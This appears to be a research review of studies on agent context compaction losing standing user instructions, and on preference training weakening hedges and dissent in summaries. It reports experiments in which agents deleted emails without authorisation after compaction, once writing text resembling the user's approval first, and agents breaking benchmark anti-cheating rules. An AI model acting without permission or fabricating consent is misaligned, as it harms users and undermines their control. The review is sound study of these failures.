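1. The agent counts the tokens (words and parts of words) in the conversation. Compaction starts when the count passes a threshold below the limit of the context window.
2. The agent sends the whole conversation to the model with a fixed prompt that asks for a summary.
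3. The summary replaces the conversation.
4. The agent carries on from the summary, often without a new message from the user, until the window fills up again.

Other agents differ in the details. Claude Code, for example, first tries steps that need less computation, such as shortening large tool outputs. Agents often keep the full record on disk, but the model no longer sees it. Going back to the record each time would be slow and expensive. For a history of 800,000 tokens, Tirmazi and colleagues estimate that a fresh 100,000-token summary from Claude Fable 5 would cost $13 and take about 26 minutes.

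Each later compaction therefore starts from the previous summary and whatever has happened since. Anything the first summary left out is lost unless the user repeats it or the agent finds it again, for instance in a file. Codex shows users a warning that "long threads and multiple compactions can cause the model to be less accurate".

The model also writes the summary without knowing what will come next. For example, an instruction never to send emails may not matter until hours later, when an email comes up.

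### The inbox experiment

In February 2026, an alignment director at Meta reported that her agent had started deleting her emails, although she had told it to confirm before acting. The deletions reportedly began after compaction, when a summary replaced the earlier conversation. *Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang et al., 2026) tested a similar situation with an agent running on gpt-oss-120b. The agent was given an inbox of 460 emails and asked to suggest which ones to delete, with the instruction "don't act until I tell you to". This instruction was the only safeguard against the agent deleting emails.

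The agent's context was compacted once, at 100,000 tokens, before the agent had gone through the whole inbox. A scripted user then told it to keep going but never authorised any deletions. The agent made deletions in 30 of 100 sessions, all of them after compaction. When the user restated the rule in the first message after compaction, the number fell to 13.

The 100 sessions are not fully independent, because each summary was used for five of them. Wang and colleagues ran the agent 20 times up to compaction, then continued from each summary five times, each time with a different phrase, such as "Keep going" or "Go on". The rule was still present in 25 of the 100 sessions, so 5 of the 20 summaries had kept it. The other 15 had lost it, although the summarising prompt had a section for constraints and preferences.

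The agent deleted emails in 28 of the 75 sessions without the rule (37%) and in 2 of the 25 with it (8%). This is good evidence that losing the rule mattered, although the sessions used only 15 different summaries without the rule and 5 with it.

The before-and-after comparison is also weak because the agent was further through its task after compaction, and no control group covered the same stretch with the full history. The test of the reminder partly makes up for this, because the sessions with and without it started from the same summaries and mailboxes. The reminder prevented more than half of the violations, but not all of them. In one session, the agent wrote something resembling the user's approval and then deleted an email. In another, it asked for confirmation and called the delete tool at the same time, eventually deleting eight emails.

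### Where the 17% comes from

Wang and colleagues then tested 15 standing instructions, which they call side constraints. These included drafting emails instead of sending them, searching the web before every answer, using metric units and replying only in bullet points. They added one instruction at a time, introduced by "For the rest of this session", to the first user message of 150 long conversations.

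The conversations were tasks in which an agent used tools, research that an agent did after a single request, or ordinary chats. Most were about 100,000 tokens long, and the summaries were on average 182 times shorter. GPT-5.4 judged whether each summary still contained the instruction. In a check of 50 summaries, its judgments all matched a human annotator's.

The table shows retention as a percentage. "Anthropic" is a general prompt to include anything useful for continuing the task. "Pi" is the prompt from the inbox experiment, which has a section for constraints.

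| Method | Tool use | Research | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep only the last five turns | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Delete individual words (LLMLingua-2) | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Gemma 4 E4B, Anthropic | 12.5 | 3.6 | 2.0 |
| Qwen3 30B, Anthropic | 2.1 | 1.1 | 3.3 |
| gpt-oss-120b, Anthropic | 18.5 | 8.4 | 1.3 |
| gpt-oss-120b, Pi | 36.3 | 19.6 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.4-mini, Anthropic | 53.7 | 26.0 | 28.3 |
| GPT-5.4-mini, Pi | 88.4 | 98.0 | 6.7 |

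The paper's headline figure of 17% matches the plain average of these 24 numbers, so it depends heavily on which methods the researchers included and doesn't estimate the risk for a typical user. Two of the methods don't write summaries and kept almost nothing. The four combinations with open-weight models average 9%, and the two with GPT-5.4-mini average 50%, even though its conversations were more than twice as long.

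No method did well on the chats. Wang and colleagues suggest that the many turns and changes of topic made the chats harder. They built each one by joining about 128 real ChatGPT conversations, and an ordinary user would rarely ask about so many unrelated things after giving an instruction.

### Length, position and repetition

Summaries kept about 90% of user instructions from tool-use conversations of 10,000 tokens, and a smaller share as the conversations grew. The summaries stayed about the same length, so they had less room for each part of a longer conversation.

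Retention also depended heavily on where the instruction appeared. With gpt-oss-120b and the Pi prompt, retention in the tool-use conversations was 36% for an instruction in the first user message, 57% for one in the middle and 80% for one in the last. Halving the conversation length to 50,000 tokens raised these figures to 59%, 70% and 81%. Wang and colleagues think an instruction is more likely to be retained the closer it is to the request for a summary, which comes at the very end. The figures fit this explanation, since halving the conversation moves an early instruction much closer to the end but barely moves a late one.

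Repeating an instruction also helped. Most of the gains came within the first ten mentions, and they levelled off by about thirty. Few users would repeat a rule even ten times, but emphasizing it is easier. With gpt-oss-120b and the Anthropic prompt, adding "This is an important constraint" raised retention in the tool-use conversations from 9% to 22%. Also saying that the instruction applied for the rest of the session raised retention only to 24%.

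Summaries lose real instructions as well as artificially inserted ones. Wang and colleagues collected 126 real instructions from software issues that coding agents had worked on, such as a request to ignore certain error messages. The best method kept 28.6% of them.

### What effective retention measures

To measure compliance as well as retention, Wang and colleagues followed each summary with a request and two possible responses. If the user had asked to see emails before the agent sent them, for example, one response would show a draft and the other would send the email. A model that has never seen the instruction will still choose correctly about half the time, so the researchers correct for this:

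effective retention = (compliance after compaction − compliance without the instruction) ÷ (compliance with a reminder − compliance without the instruction)

The reminder repeats the instruction after the summary, immediately before the request. In the tool-use conversations, with the Anthropic prompt and gpt-oss-120b as both summariser and test model, compliance was 46.1% without the instruction, 58.5% after compaction and 98.3% with the reminder. Effective retention was (58.5 − 46.1) ÷ (98.3 − 46.1), or 23.8%. A score of 0% means the model behaved as if nobody had given the instruction, and 100% means the summary worked as well as a reminder.

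A small score is weak evidence that a method kept any instructions. LLMLingua-2 kept none of the instructions in these conversations but still scored 7.5%, perhaps because shortening the context changed the model's choices in other ways.

The formula also compares compaction with a fresh reminder rather than the original conversation. When gpt-oss-120b had the entire conversation, including the instruction, it complied only 65.1% of the time, which gives 36% in the formula. Most of the shortfall in this test therefore existed before compaction, because the model often failed to apply an instruction it had received 100,000 tokens earlier.

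The results were different in a test of six of the instructions where the model wrote its own response or called a tool instead of choosing between two answers. The table compares compliance in per cent.

| What the model had | All 15, two choices | The six, two choices | The six, free response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full history without the instruction | 46.1 | 43.3 | 27.8 |
| Summary | 58.5 | 49.3 | 31.8 |
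| Full history with the instruction | 65.1 | 66.0 | 73.4 |
| Summary and reminder | 98.3 | 97.0 | 99.7 |

In the free responses, the instruction raised compliance by almost 46 points with the full history but by only 4 points after compaction. This is the paper's clearest evidence that compaction itself weakens the instruction's effect, and free responses are also closer to how people use agents. The scores exclude responses the judge marked as too unclear to classify, but counting all of those as compliant or all as violations would still leave a large gap.

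How much compaction reduces compliance depends on the model that continues the work. When Qwen3 30B answered the two-choice questions, it followed the instruction 45.7% of the time when given the full history and 59.8% when given the summary. It had almost completely ignored the instruction in the long conversation, so compaction could do little further harm.

### Storing instructions separately

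The success of the reminders suggests keeping the instructions separate from the summary. Wang and colleagues had a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, read each user message as it arrived and add any standing instruction to a list. After compaction, the agent received the summary followed by the list.

The list contained 90.3% of the instructions from the chats, 93.7% from the tool-use conversations and 95.1% from the research. Compliance rose from about 54% to between 93% and 96%, compared with 59 to 71% for gpt-oss-120b with the full conversations. Reading all the user messages took at most 13 seconds per conversation.

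Improving the summarising prompt was much less effective than using a separate model. Explicitly asking for every instruction that should continue to apply raised retention in the chats from 1.3% to 24.8% for gpt-oss-120b and from 3.3% to 37.6% for Qwen3 30B. The separate model's task is easier because it involves only one user message at a time and doesn't require choosing which instructions to include in a summary of everything else.

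The results probably overstate how well the list would work in practice. The model is prompted to list instructions that would clearly still apply several turns later, and the test instructions were easy to recognise because they began with "For the rest of this session". Wang and colleagues don't report how the list performed on the 126 real instructions, or how often it included requests that were never meant to last.

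The description also doesn't include a step for removing an instruction. If the user in the inbox experiment later wrote, "Go ahead and delete them", the list would still contain "don't act until I tell you to", and the model would have to work out which applied. The list of possible readings that Lin and colleagues tried had a similar weakness.

### Rules lost in long coding tasks

Most of the summaries in that study came from small or open-weight models. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tested stronger models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, on tasks that can take hours. In one benchmark, ProgramBench, an agent has to rebuild a program without seeing its source code. The task has three rules against cheating: don't copy the original program, don't use the internet, and write an original implementation.

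The rules appear once, in the first user message. The summarising prompt included a request for constraints that should persist, but on average 0.92 of the three rules were missing after the first compaction, 1.93 after the tenth and 2.65 after the thirtieth. Claude Sonnet 5 judged the summaries. A person checked 110 of them, and in most disagreements the judge had counted a missing rule as present, so the true losses may be slightly higher.

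The models differed enormously.

| Model | Mean rules missing per summary | Summaries missing all three |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.51 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.76 | 25% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 2.73 | 80% |

Some of the apparent build-up from 0.92 to 2.65 may reflect these differences between the models that wrote the summaries. With compaction at 160,000 tokens, and averaged over the benchmarks, GPT-5.3-Codex compacted about 28 times per run, GPT-5.4 about 15 times and Opus about 5 times. Most of the later summaries must therefore come from the GPT models, which lost more rules from the start.

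Salle and colleagues also examined 44 real Claude Code sessions. A model extracted 269 instructions that were still in force just before a compaction, and a judge checked whether the next summary preserved them. The summaries preserved 81% of the instructions. They lost 35.9% of instructions about how to work, such as pausing for review between phases, and 36.8% of limits on what the agent could change, but only 6.2% of requirements for the features to be built.

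### Why scores can stay level

Salle and colleagues suggest that a model writing a summary focuses on what it needs to continue the task. An agent can't finish the program if it forgets a feature, but it can if it forgets the ban on internet access. Summaries lose feature requirements much less often, which fits this explanation. Repetition could also contribute, because a feature is likely to come up again in the agent's plans and code, whereas the program contains no reminder to pause for review.

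A benchmark can miss the loss of a user's instruction if its score counts only how many tests the finished program passes. Agents save their work in files, so after compaction they can reread the code to see what they have built and what remains. They can't recover an instruction from the code if it appeared only in the conversation, but losing it doesn't lower the score.

The results mostly support this. For Opus and GPT-5.4, scores hardly changed when compaction started at 160,000 tokens instead of 380,000, even though the earlier start meant many more compactions. GPT-5.3-Codex was an exception on PaperBench, which asks agents to reproduce research papers. Its score was about 0.60 with compaction at 260,000 tokens or more, but 0.38 at 160,000.

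When Salle and colleagues gave a score of zero to any run that broke a rule, scores fell as the number of compactions rose. But runs with many compactions are also longer, which gives the agent more time to break a rule for other reasons. Of the 12 Claude Opus 4.6 runs with violations, 10 had broken a rule before the first compaction, so they would have scored zero without any compaction.

A better comparison counts each rule separately at each compaction and excludes runs in which the agent had already cheated. Agents later broke the rule in 0.6% of cases where the summary had omitted it (23 of 3,940) and 0.3% of cases where the summary had kept it (3 of 1,040). Of the instructions that became relevant again in the real sessions, agents broke 29% of those missing from the summary and 19% of the others. Both differences could easily be due to chance, and Salle and colleagues don't claim that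 the missing rules caused the violations.

The inbox experiment showed a much larger difference, probably because losing a rule does more harm when the task gives the agent a reason to break it. A user who asks for help clearing an inbox and then says "Keep going" seems to want emails deleted, so the missing rule was the main thing stopping the agent from deleting them. An agent rebuilding a program, by contrast, may have no particular reason to go online.

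### Reconciling 17% with 81%

The choice of model alone could explain why the overall retention figures in the two papers differ so much. On ProgramBench, with the same rules and summarising prompt, Opus kept 83% of the rules on average, GPT-5.4 kept 41% and GPT-5.3-Codex kept 9%. The 17% figure comes largely from weaker models, while the real sessions used Claude Code, a commercial coding agent.

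The papers also count different things. Wang and colleagues define a side constraint as one that governs how the agent does a task but leaves the goal unchanged. The 269 instructions in the real sessions include feature requirements, which describe the goal and survived best. The instructions about how to work and what not to touch are the closest match to side constraints, and about 64% of them survived. The gap to explain is therefore between 17% and 64%.

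The conversations also differed. In Wang and colleagues' main test, the user gave the instruction once, at the beginning, and about 100,000 tokens of other material followed. A user in a real session may give an instruction shortly before compaction or repeat it several times. Salle and colleagues don't break down survival by number of mentions or by position. But in Wang and colleagues' study, moving an instruction from the first user message to the last raised retention from 36% to 80%, so position could easily explain a large part of the difference in results.

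Differences between the judges probably explain less of the gap between the papers. The judge behind the 17% figure looked for a stated instruction, though it accepted paraphrases, while the judge for the real sessions also accepted instructions that the summary clearly implied. When a different model judged the real sessions, losses rose from 19% to 24.5%, a small change compared with the gap between the papers.

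People using a strong coding agent can therefore expect it to keep most of their instructions through one compaction. But they can't rely on it to keep an important rule, especially one about how to work. It is safer to repeat such a rule after compaction or put it somewhere the agent doesn't summarise. OpenCode, the agent in the benchmark experiments, puts its system prompt (the text that comes before the user's messages) back in the context after every compaction, so a rule written there would survive.

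### Loss over repeated summaries

A conversation may lose little in one compaction but much more over several. Zahn and Chana (2026), in *Facts as First-Class Objects*, planted 20 unusual project decisions in an 88-turn conversation, including a client's ban on the database Redis and a retry limit of 7 instead of the usual 3. On average over five runs, 91% of the decisions survived one compaction, 62% survived two and 46% survived three.

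If every compaction lost 9% of whatever was left, about 75% would have survived all three. The actual losses were much larger, but the summaries also went from 9 times shorter than the original material after the first compaction to 31 times shorter after the third. These figures alone can't separate the effect of repeated summarising from that of heavier compression.

Zahn and Chana also had Claude compress 2,000 invented facts about drugs into one short summary. Asked about 20 of them, it answered 8 correctly and responded that it didn't have the information for the other 12. But when project decisions were lost, the model confidently produced work that violated them. A direct question about a missing fact exposes the gap, but once the ban on Redis is lost, nothing prompts the model to check whether Redis is allowed.

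### Corrected facts in summarised memory

An instruction tells the model how to work, while a correction replaces something already in the conversation. If a summary drops the instruction "use metric units", the model falls back on its usual behaviour. Dropping a correction can leave a false statement in the summary. If the summary omits the librarian's correction about December but keeps her original sentence, the board will read that late opening may become permanent.

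The results for instructions therefore can't be assumed to hold for corrections. A separate list of instructions wouldn't necessarily preserve corrections either, because the prompt Wang and colleagues wrote for their list tells the model to leave out one-off corrections.

Dennis, Shabahang and colleagues (2026) ran the closest substantial test in *Beyond Inference-Only Deployment*. They had Claude Sonnet 4 write ten long conversations about software projects, then compacted each one three times, adding about 60,000 tokens of new work after every compaction. A small model, Qwen2.5-7B, answered 1,146 questions about the original conversations. The table shows the percentage it got right.

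| Subject of the questions | No history | After three compactions | Full history |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user's preferences | 31.8 | 62.0 | 91.1 |
| Errors and their fixes | 9.1 | 36.3 | 93.0 |
| Facts about the project | 7.7 | 31.5 | 89.3 |

Some of the preferences were easy to guess without any history, so effective retention gives a fairer comparison. By that measure, with the full history as the upper limit, 51% of the preferences survived, compared with 32% of the fixes (which Dennis and colleagues call "procedural corrections") and 29% of the project facts. Most of the loss happened at the first compaction, when overall accuracy fell from 90.1% to 43.2%.

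Preferences about how to work were recalled best in this test, but instructions of this kind were among the most easily lost in the real coding sessions. Dennis and colleagues think summaries tend to keep explicit directives. Their conversations were also artificial. A small model had to find each answer among 60,000 tokens of newer material, so it may have given some wrong answers because it failed to find information that was still there.

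The "corrections" are also mostly lessons from debugging, not cases where a user says that the model has misunderstood. One replaces a correct belief with the false claim that Python's standard library has no `hmac.new()` function. The test would count losing this correction as an error, even though the model would be better informed without it. The experiment shows that specific fixes are easily lost, but it doesn't test what happens when a summary has limited room for both an old statement and its correction.

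Tests of long-term memory come closer to this problem, since many include facts that change, but their scoring can miss part of it. *From Retrieval to Reconstruction* (2026) reproduces the judge's prompt for such questions in LongMemEval, a benchmark for chat assistants. The judge must accept an answer that gives the updated information, even if it also contains the old information. The benchmark can therefore show whether a correction survived, but not whether the old information is gone from the answer.

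*MemOps* (2026) is more suitable because its questions are designed to expose systems that keep using an old value after a correction. *Memory Echo in Single-Agent Long-Term Memory* (2026) tracks old answers that remain in a system's stored notes. In one example, the system retrieved five notes about what a woman called Caroline had done to help children. One contained the corrected answer and the other four were traces of the old one, but the system still answered correctly. The correction was at the top of the list, and the note below it marked the old answer as outdated. One success is little evidence of how often this works, but it suggests that a memory can safely keep an outdated claim if it clearly marks the claim as outdated.

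Keeping more of the original wording may also help. In *UTILMEM* (2026), memory systems that preserved more of the original turns did better on detail-dependent tasks than systems that compressed heavily. The test didn't focus on corrections, and the researchers caution that the way they selected the tasks contributed to the result.

Compaction could even make corrections more effective. If the librarian's conversation were summarized as "The board is to decide whether to extend the trial to December", the mistaken version would be gone, and the model could no longer confuse it with the corrected one. No known experiment measures how often this happens. Researchers could place corrections at different points in long conversations and check whether each summary contains the old version, the new one, both or neither. They could then have a model continue from each summary and see which version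 it uses.

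## Whether training for clarity costs nuance and disagreement

A dropped "possible", a neutral essay and a forgotten rule about emails may have little in common except that a language model wrote the text. Some researchers suspect a shared cause, though. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that preference training, which adjusts a model towards the outputs that raters prefer, led newer models to generalise more. Abdulhai and colleagues suggest that it rewards text most readers find convincing, whatever the writer meant. The suspicion combines three claims:

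1. Raters prefer text that is plain, confident and tidy.
2. Preference training makes models write more of it.
3. Models' summaries therefore keep fewer hedges and less disagreement.

The first two could be true without the third, because a model could answer questions confidently in its own voice and still report other people's doubts accurately.

### How a small preference becomes a habit

Preference training usually starts with people comparing two outputs for the same prompt. Developers use these choices to train a *reward model*, which gives each output a score. In the standard formula, called the Bradley-Terry model, the difference between two scores predicts how often raters choose one output over the other:

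P(A preferred to B) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(reward of A − reward of B))

Developers then train the language model to earn high rewards, with a penalty for moving away from the model they started with. As Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, set out, this training maximises

average reward − β × (divergence from the starting model)

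The divergence measures how much the two models' output probabilities differ, and β is the strength of the penalty. The best possible solution has a simple form:

probability after training ∝ probability before training × e^(reward ÷ β)

Suppose raters compare two summaries of the librarian's notes, a tidy one and one that keeps "may" and Dana's objection. If 60% of raters choose the tidy one, the reward gap is ln(0.6 ÷ 0.4), or about 0.405. With a penalty strength of 0.1 and a starting model that is equally likely to write either summary, the odds in favour of the tidy one become e^(0.405 ÷ 0.1), or about 58 to 1. The trained model therefore writes the tidy summary about 98% of the time, even though 40% of raters preferred the other one.

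| Penalty strength β | Odds of the tidy summary | Share of outputs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 to 1 | 60% |
| 0.5 | 2.25 to 1 | 69% |
| 0.1 | 58 to 1 | 98% |
| 0.01 | about 4 × 10¹⁷ to 1 | practically 100% |

According to Slocum and colleagues, developers typically set the strength between 0.01 and 0.1. In their example, if 80% of people prefer one answer, a model trained at a strength of 0.1 gives that answer 99.9999% of the time.

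The calculation is idealised. It allows only two summaries, whereas a real model can write countless ones. It also assumes that the reward model reproduces the raters' choices exactly, that no other reward is involved, and that training reaches the mathematical optimum. The result also depends on the starting odds. If the original model wrote the careful summary nine times out of ten, the trained one would write the tidy version about 87% of the time instead of 98%. The effect of β depends on the scale of the rewards, since doubling every reward is equivalent to halving β.

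Amplification can help. Slocum and colleagues note that raters disagreed 37% of the time in the preference data they used, and that much of this disagreement is probably noise. If 60% of raters spot the better summary and the others choose carelessly, a model that writes the better one 98% of the time is an improvement. The formula also applies regardless of style, so if 60% of raters preferred the careful summary, the model would write that one 98% of the time.

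Slocum and colleagues propose splitting the penalty in two, so that developers can control the variety of outputs separately from closeness to the starting model. At one setting, and with equal starting odds, the model would write the tidy summary 60% of the time, matching the raters. This makes sense for opinions or stories, but it is less useful for summaries, because a board that reads only one doesn't benefit from knowing that the model would have mentioned Dana in four out of ten attempts.

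### What raters reward

Readers seem to find simplified text easier to understand. In *A Human-in-the-Loop Corpus for LLM-Based Simplification of Scientific Summaries* (Im and Färber, 2026), GPT-4o mini simplified expert-written summaries of computational linguistics papers. Readers from other scientific and technical fields compared each simplified version with the original, in no fixed order. They favoured the model's version for ease of understanding in 73 of 92 judgments and for simple sentences in 70. Judgments of naturalness were closer, with 42 showing no difference and 14 favouring the original.

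The simpler versions lost some precision. One original reported an F1 score of 86.6% for a method of parsing sentences. The model's version called this an "accuracy" of 86.6% and added that the method "performed quite well". In another version, an "arbitrary threshold" became a "chosen limit", which omits the fact that the researchers had no particular reason for choosing it. Im and Färber based their conclusion about precision on examples and readers' comments, and did not measure how often such changes occurred.

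The questions also favoured the simpler text, since the one about understanding told readers to consider "easier words, clear phrases, no ambiguity". The readers weren't specialists, so they were unlikely to notice that the simpler text reported an F1 score as accuracy. The study shows that people can find a version clearer even when it misreports a detail, but it doesn't show that they would still choose it if they knew about the error. Im and Färber's similarity scores imply that the model's versions were almost word for word the same as the originals, yet two of the published examples reword nearly every sentence.

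*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) tested confidence more directly by generating outputs that varied in assertiveness. Annotators preferred the more assertive ones, and overall ratings gave too little weight to factual errors. A likely reason, suggested in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026), is that annotators under time pressure may judge by surface features. This would be a particular problem for summaries, because a rater can quickly see whether a summary reads well but has to study the source to notice a missing hedge.

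When Peters and colleagues asked people which wording best reports a finding, however, most of those who picked one preferred a hedged version. This may be because the question drew attention to the strength of the claim, which a rater comparing two whole answers may never think about.

*Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) cites earlier findings that preference models and automatic evaluators favour longer responses, and longer responses would have more room for qualifications and dissent.

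### Reward models that mark down hedges

A reward model can turn raters' leanings into a consistent bias. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models, including the one that led a major leaderboard at the time, on questions about general knowledge, reasoning and maths. It added "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to the start of some answers and compared the scores. A sensible ranking would put a direct correct answer first, then a hedged correct one, then a hedged wrong one, and a direct wrong one last.

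All five reward models preferred direct wrong answers to hedged wrong ones. Their accuracy at choosing a correct answer over a wrong one fell by 22.6% on average when the correct answer contained a hedge. Training a model on such scores could therefore teach it to sound sure even when it is wrong.

*Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) describes research from 2024 in which reward models gave negative scores to statements with weakening phrases and scored plain statements higher than ones with strengthening phrases. The same research found that models without preference training were less overconfident.

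The hedges in these tests differ from those in a summary. "I'm not entirely sure" expresses the answerer's own doubt about a question with a known answer, and marking it down is reasonable if the answerer should know. "The scan may show pneumonia" reports the radiologist's doubt. A reward model might score the two alike, but Fein and colleagues tested only the first kind. They also did not examine whether language models trained with these reward models pick up the bias.

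They also found that an older reward model favoured long answers to maths problems, while several newer ones favoured short answers and sometimes preferred a short wrong answer to a long correct one. The newer models' developers had selected training data to remove the preference for length and seem to have overcorrected. If the same bias applies to summaries, it would discourage the extra words needed to say who disagrees and why.

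Some developers penalise hedges on purpose. The training method for image captions in *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026) counts phrases such as "possibly", "appears" and "might be". It allows a certain number, depending on the caption's length, and each one beyond that cuts the reward by about 10%, so five extra hedges reduce it to 61% of its original value. The penalty has a sensible purpose, because a judge will rarely mark "possibly a dog" as false, and a model can therefore avoid errors by hedging everything. But a penalty that counts words applies equally to evasive and accurate hedges. If it were used for summaries of radiology reports, it could lower a model's reward for keeping the hedges in a cautious report.

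### Narrower views

Much of the research on disagreement concerns the range of opinions that models express. *PERSPECTRA* (2026) reviews studies from 2023 to 2025 in which preference training concentrated models' answers to survey questions on a few options and moved them towards majority views. *Narrative Flattening* (2026) reports a similar narrowing in fiction. By the end of training, differences in style between three kinds of story were more than 90% smaller than in human writing.

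Training a model to imitate example answers can reduce the diversity of its output more than preference training does. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) follows two versions of a model through the same three stages: imitating example answers, learning from preferences, and reinforcement learning. One version lost 62% of its original diversity at the imitation stage, and the other lost 38%. Preference training then removed more diversity from the second version than from the first, which had less left to lose.

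A model can also lose variety across its outputs without losing disagreement within each one. If it always writes the same summary of the librarian's notes, that summary can still include Dana's objection. Variety matters less for a summary than whether the model can recognise and express a position it wouldn't choose itself.

Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, tested this ability with everyday dilemmas that have two reasonable answers, such as one that puts personal choice first and one that puts the group first. They trained copies of three models to favour one side and tested them at intervals. Each time, the models answered without guidance, answered after being told to follow a stated value, and identified which of two answers expressed that value.

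With the simplest training method, the models were choosing the favoured side on nearly all new questions early in the first pass through the training data. As training continued, they became worse at arguing for or choosing the other side when asked. In most of these failures, the model could no longer tell which answer expressed which value. In only a small share, it recognised the right answer but chose the other. The models also became worse at this on topics outside the training data.

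This is the best evidence for a link between one-sided training and poor reporting of disagreement, since a model that can't tell which statement expresses a view is unlikely to summarise that view well. But the experiment differs from real summarising. Dierking and colleagues deliberately trained on one side only and don't present the result as a description of commercial models, whose training combines many goals. The models also had no source text that already stated the opposing view. Their ability to argue for the other side lasted longer when they wrote free answers than when they chose between options, and some could still argue for a position they no longer selected. Summarising is closer to writing than to choosing, so the loss might be smaller in summaries.

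### Summaries before and after preference training

A direct test would compare one model's summaries of the same documents before and after preference training, counting the hedges and minority positions that survive in each. There is no known published test of this kind.

The nearest comparison measures factual consistency. *Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics* (Ye, Santos-Rodriguez and Simpson, 2026) compares versions of three models that summarised Reddit posts in a single sentence. Some versions were trained on people's overall preferences between summaries, and others on pairs of summaries ranked by automatic factuality scores. The table shows AlignScore, which measures how well the source supports the summary on a scale from 0 to 100.

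| Model | Baseline | Trained on human preferences | Trained on factuality scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| BART | 84.9 | 73.1 | 94.2 |
| GPT-J | 89.6 | 81.5 | 93.8 |
| LLaMA 3.2 | 91.4 | 90.2 | 93.5 |

Training on human preferences lowered the score for all three models, and by a lot for the two older ones, BART and GPT-J. A second measure, FactCC, fell for BART and LLaMA but rose for GPT-J. LLaMA 3.2 had already gone through preference training before its release, so only BART and GPT-J allow a comparison with a model that hadn't. Both are small and predate ChatGPT.

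AlignScore might fall when a summary turns "may" into "has", because the source supports the stronger claim less well. Like any check that starts from the summary's claims, it would not detect that Dana is missing. The results therefore make it more plausible that preference training weakens hedges, but they provide almost no evidence about its effect on dissent.

Training on factuality scores also had a drawback. When GPT-4o mini judged overall quality, it preferred summaries from models trained this way to those from models trained on human preferences in only 39 to 43% of comparisons. The reasons it gave favoured more detailed summaries. Ye and colleagues found that their models' summaries were more abstract and left out details that might have introduced errors. A model can therefore score higher on factuality by writing less, which reduces invented facts but could make omissions worse.

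Comparing different commercial models can't replace testing a model before and after preference training, because the models differ in far more than that training. The amount of overgeneralisation also varies among models trained this way. GPT-3.5 and the Claude models, which generalised least in the study by Peters and Chin-Yee, had all undergone preference training.

Researchers could run the missing test on models whose developers release a copy from each stage of training. The summaries would have to be the same length at every stage, because a model that learned to write shorter summaries would drop hedges for that reason alone.

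### Other explanations

Compression is the simplest rival explanation. A summary far shorter than its source will omit most of it, however the developers trained the model. This can easily explain lost instructions and missing minority opinions, but less easily why claims become stronger, since changing "may have brought in" to "has brought in" saves only one word. Models also often changed the certainty of sentences that Belem and colleagues had asked them to paraphrase rather than shorten.

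Models may also have learned the habit from people. The imitation stage uses human-written examples, and Ye and colleagues note that some reference summaries contain invented details. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* adds that words for certainty are unevenly distributed in training data and vary by subject. News releases also broaden findings, as Utrecht University's did. But the medical experts who wrote for *NEJM Journal Watch* generalised no more often than the original articles did, so a model that imitated them would have learned caution.

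The prompt also matters, because asking for the main conclusion, or for a version the general public can understand, encourages the model to drop qualifications. Rewrites for patients kept the right level of certainty less often than summaries for clinicians, though simplifying single sentences usually changed certainty less than paraphrasing them. Better prompts recovered some of the losses in several studies, so training had not removed those models' ability to report evidence carefully. Preference training could still have made their default summaries less careful, and those are the summaries most users get.

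For agents, the likeliest pressure on summaries comes from rewards for completing tasks rather than from training for clarity. A developer can train an agent to summarise its own work and reward it when it then finishes the task. The agent would lose reward if its summary dropped a required feature, but not if it dropped an instruction such as "pause for review". This fits the coding sessions that Salle and colleagues examined, where summaries lost instructions about how to work far more often than required features. But repetition could also explain that difference, and the study did not examine how developers had trained the models.

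Finally, models may be bad at choosing words for uncertainty. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil, 2026) tested nine models, including GPT-5.4, on describing simulated predictions with phrases such as "very likely" or "somewhat uncertain". Their choices were consistent but often didn't follow the order of the numbers, especially for uncertainty. Giving the models the relevant statistics directly did not solve the problem. This weakness matters when a source expresses doubt in numbers, but it can't explain why a model drops a hedge that is already in words, because the model only has to copy it.

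### Training for clarity and caution together

The formulas don't make clarity and caution incompatible, since they amplify whatever the training data rewards. In *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025) trained models to attach suitable hedges to short answers. For each question, they sampled ten answers from the model and estimated its confidence in each one from how rarely the others contradicted it. Another model then worked a matching phrase into the answer, using a table based on how people interpret such phrases. For example, confidence between 40 and 55% became "possible", and confidence above 90% became "certain". Finally, they trained the original model on the hedged answers.

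They scored an answer by how closely its wording matched the model's confidence:

faithfulness = 1 − average |confidence expressed − actual confidence|

If a model states something as certain (1.0) but has a confidence of 0.45, the answer scores 0.45. When scores are averaged across levels of confidence, a model whose hedges are unrelated to its confidence scores about 0.5, and one whose hedges match its confidence perfectly scores 1. The three models initially scored 0.52 to 0.53. Prompting them to express uncertainty raised their scores to 0.55 to 0.59, and training raised them to 0.71 to 0.79. For the largest of the three, accuracy on three sets of questions fell by 0.5 to 3.6 percentage points.

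Many of the new answers are still short and clear, such as "It is very likely that Woody Allen was the director of *Anything Else*." Others are faithful but unhelpful. When asked who directed *Two of Us*, the model answered that it was unlikely to be Bryan Elsley, which leaves the reader wondering why it mentioned him.

Other studies also found that the default can be improved. *MetaFaith* (2025) found that models without special instructions gave highly decisive answers even when very uncertain, and that asking for uncertainty raised faithfulness by up to 0.2. In *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025), both explicit prompts and fine-tuning made hedges match accuracy more closely. These results all concern a model's doubts about its own answers. A model could learn to hedge those well and still leave a radiologist's "possible" out of a summary or, worse, replace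 it with a phrase that reflects the model's own confidence.

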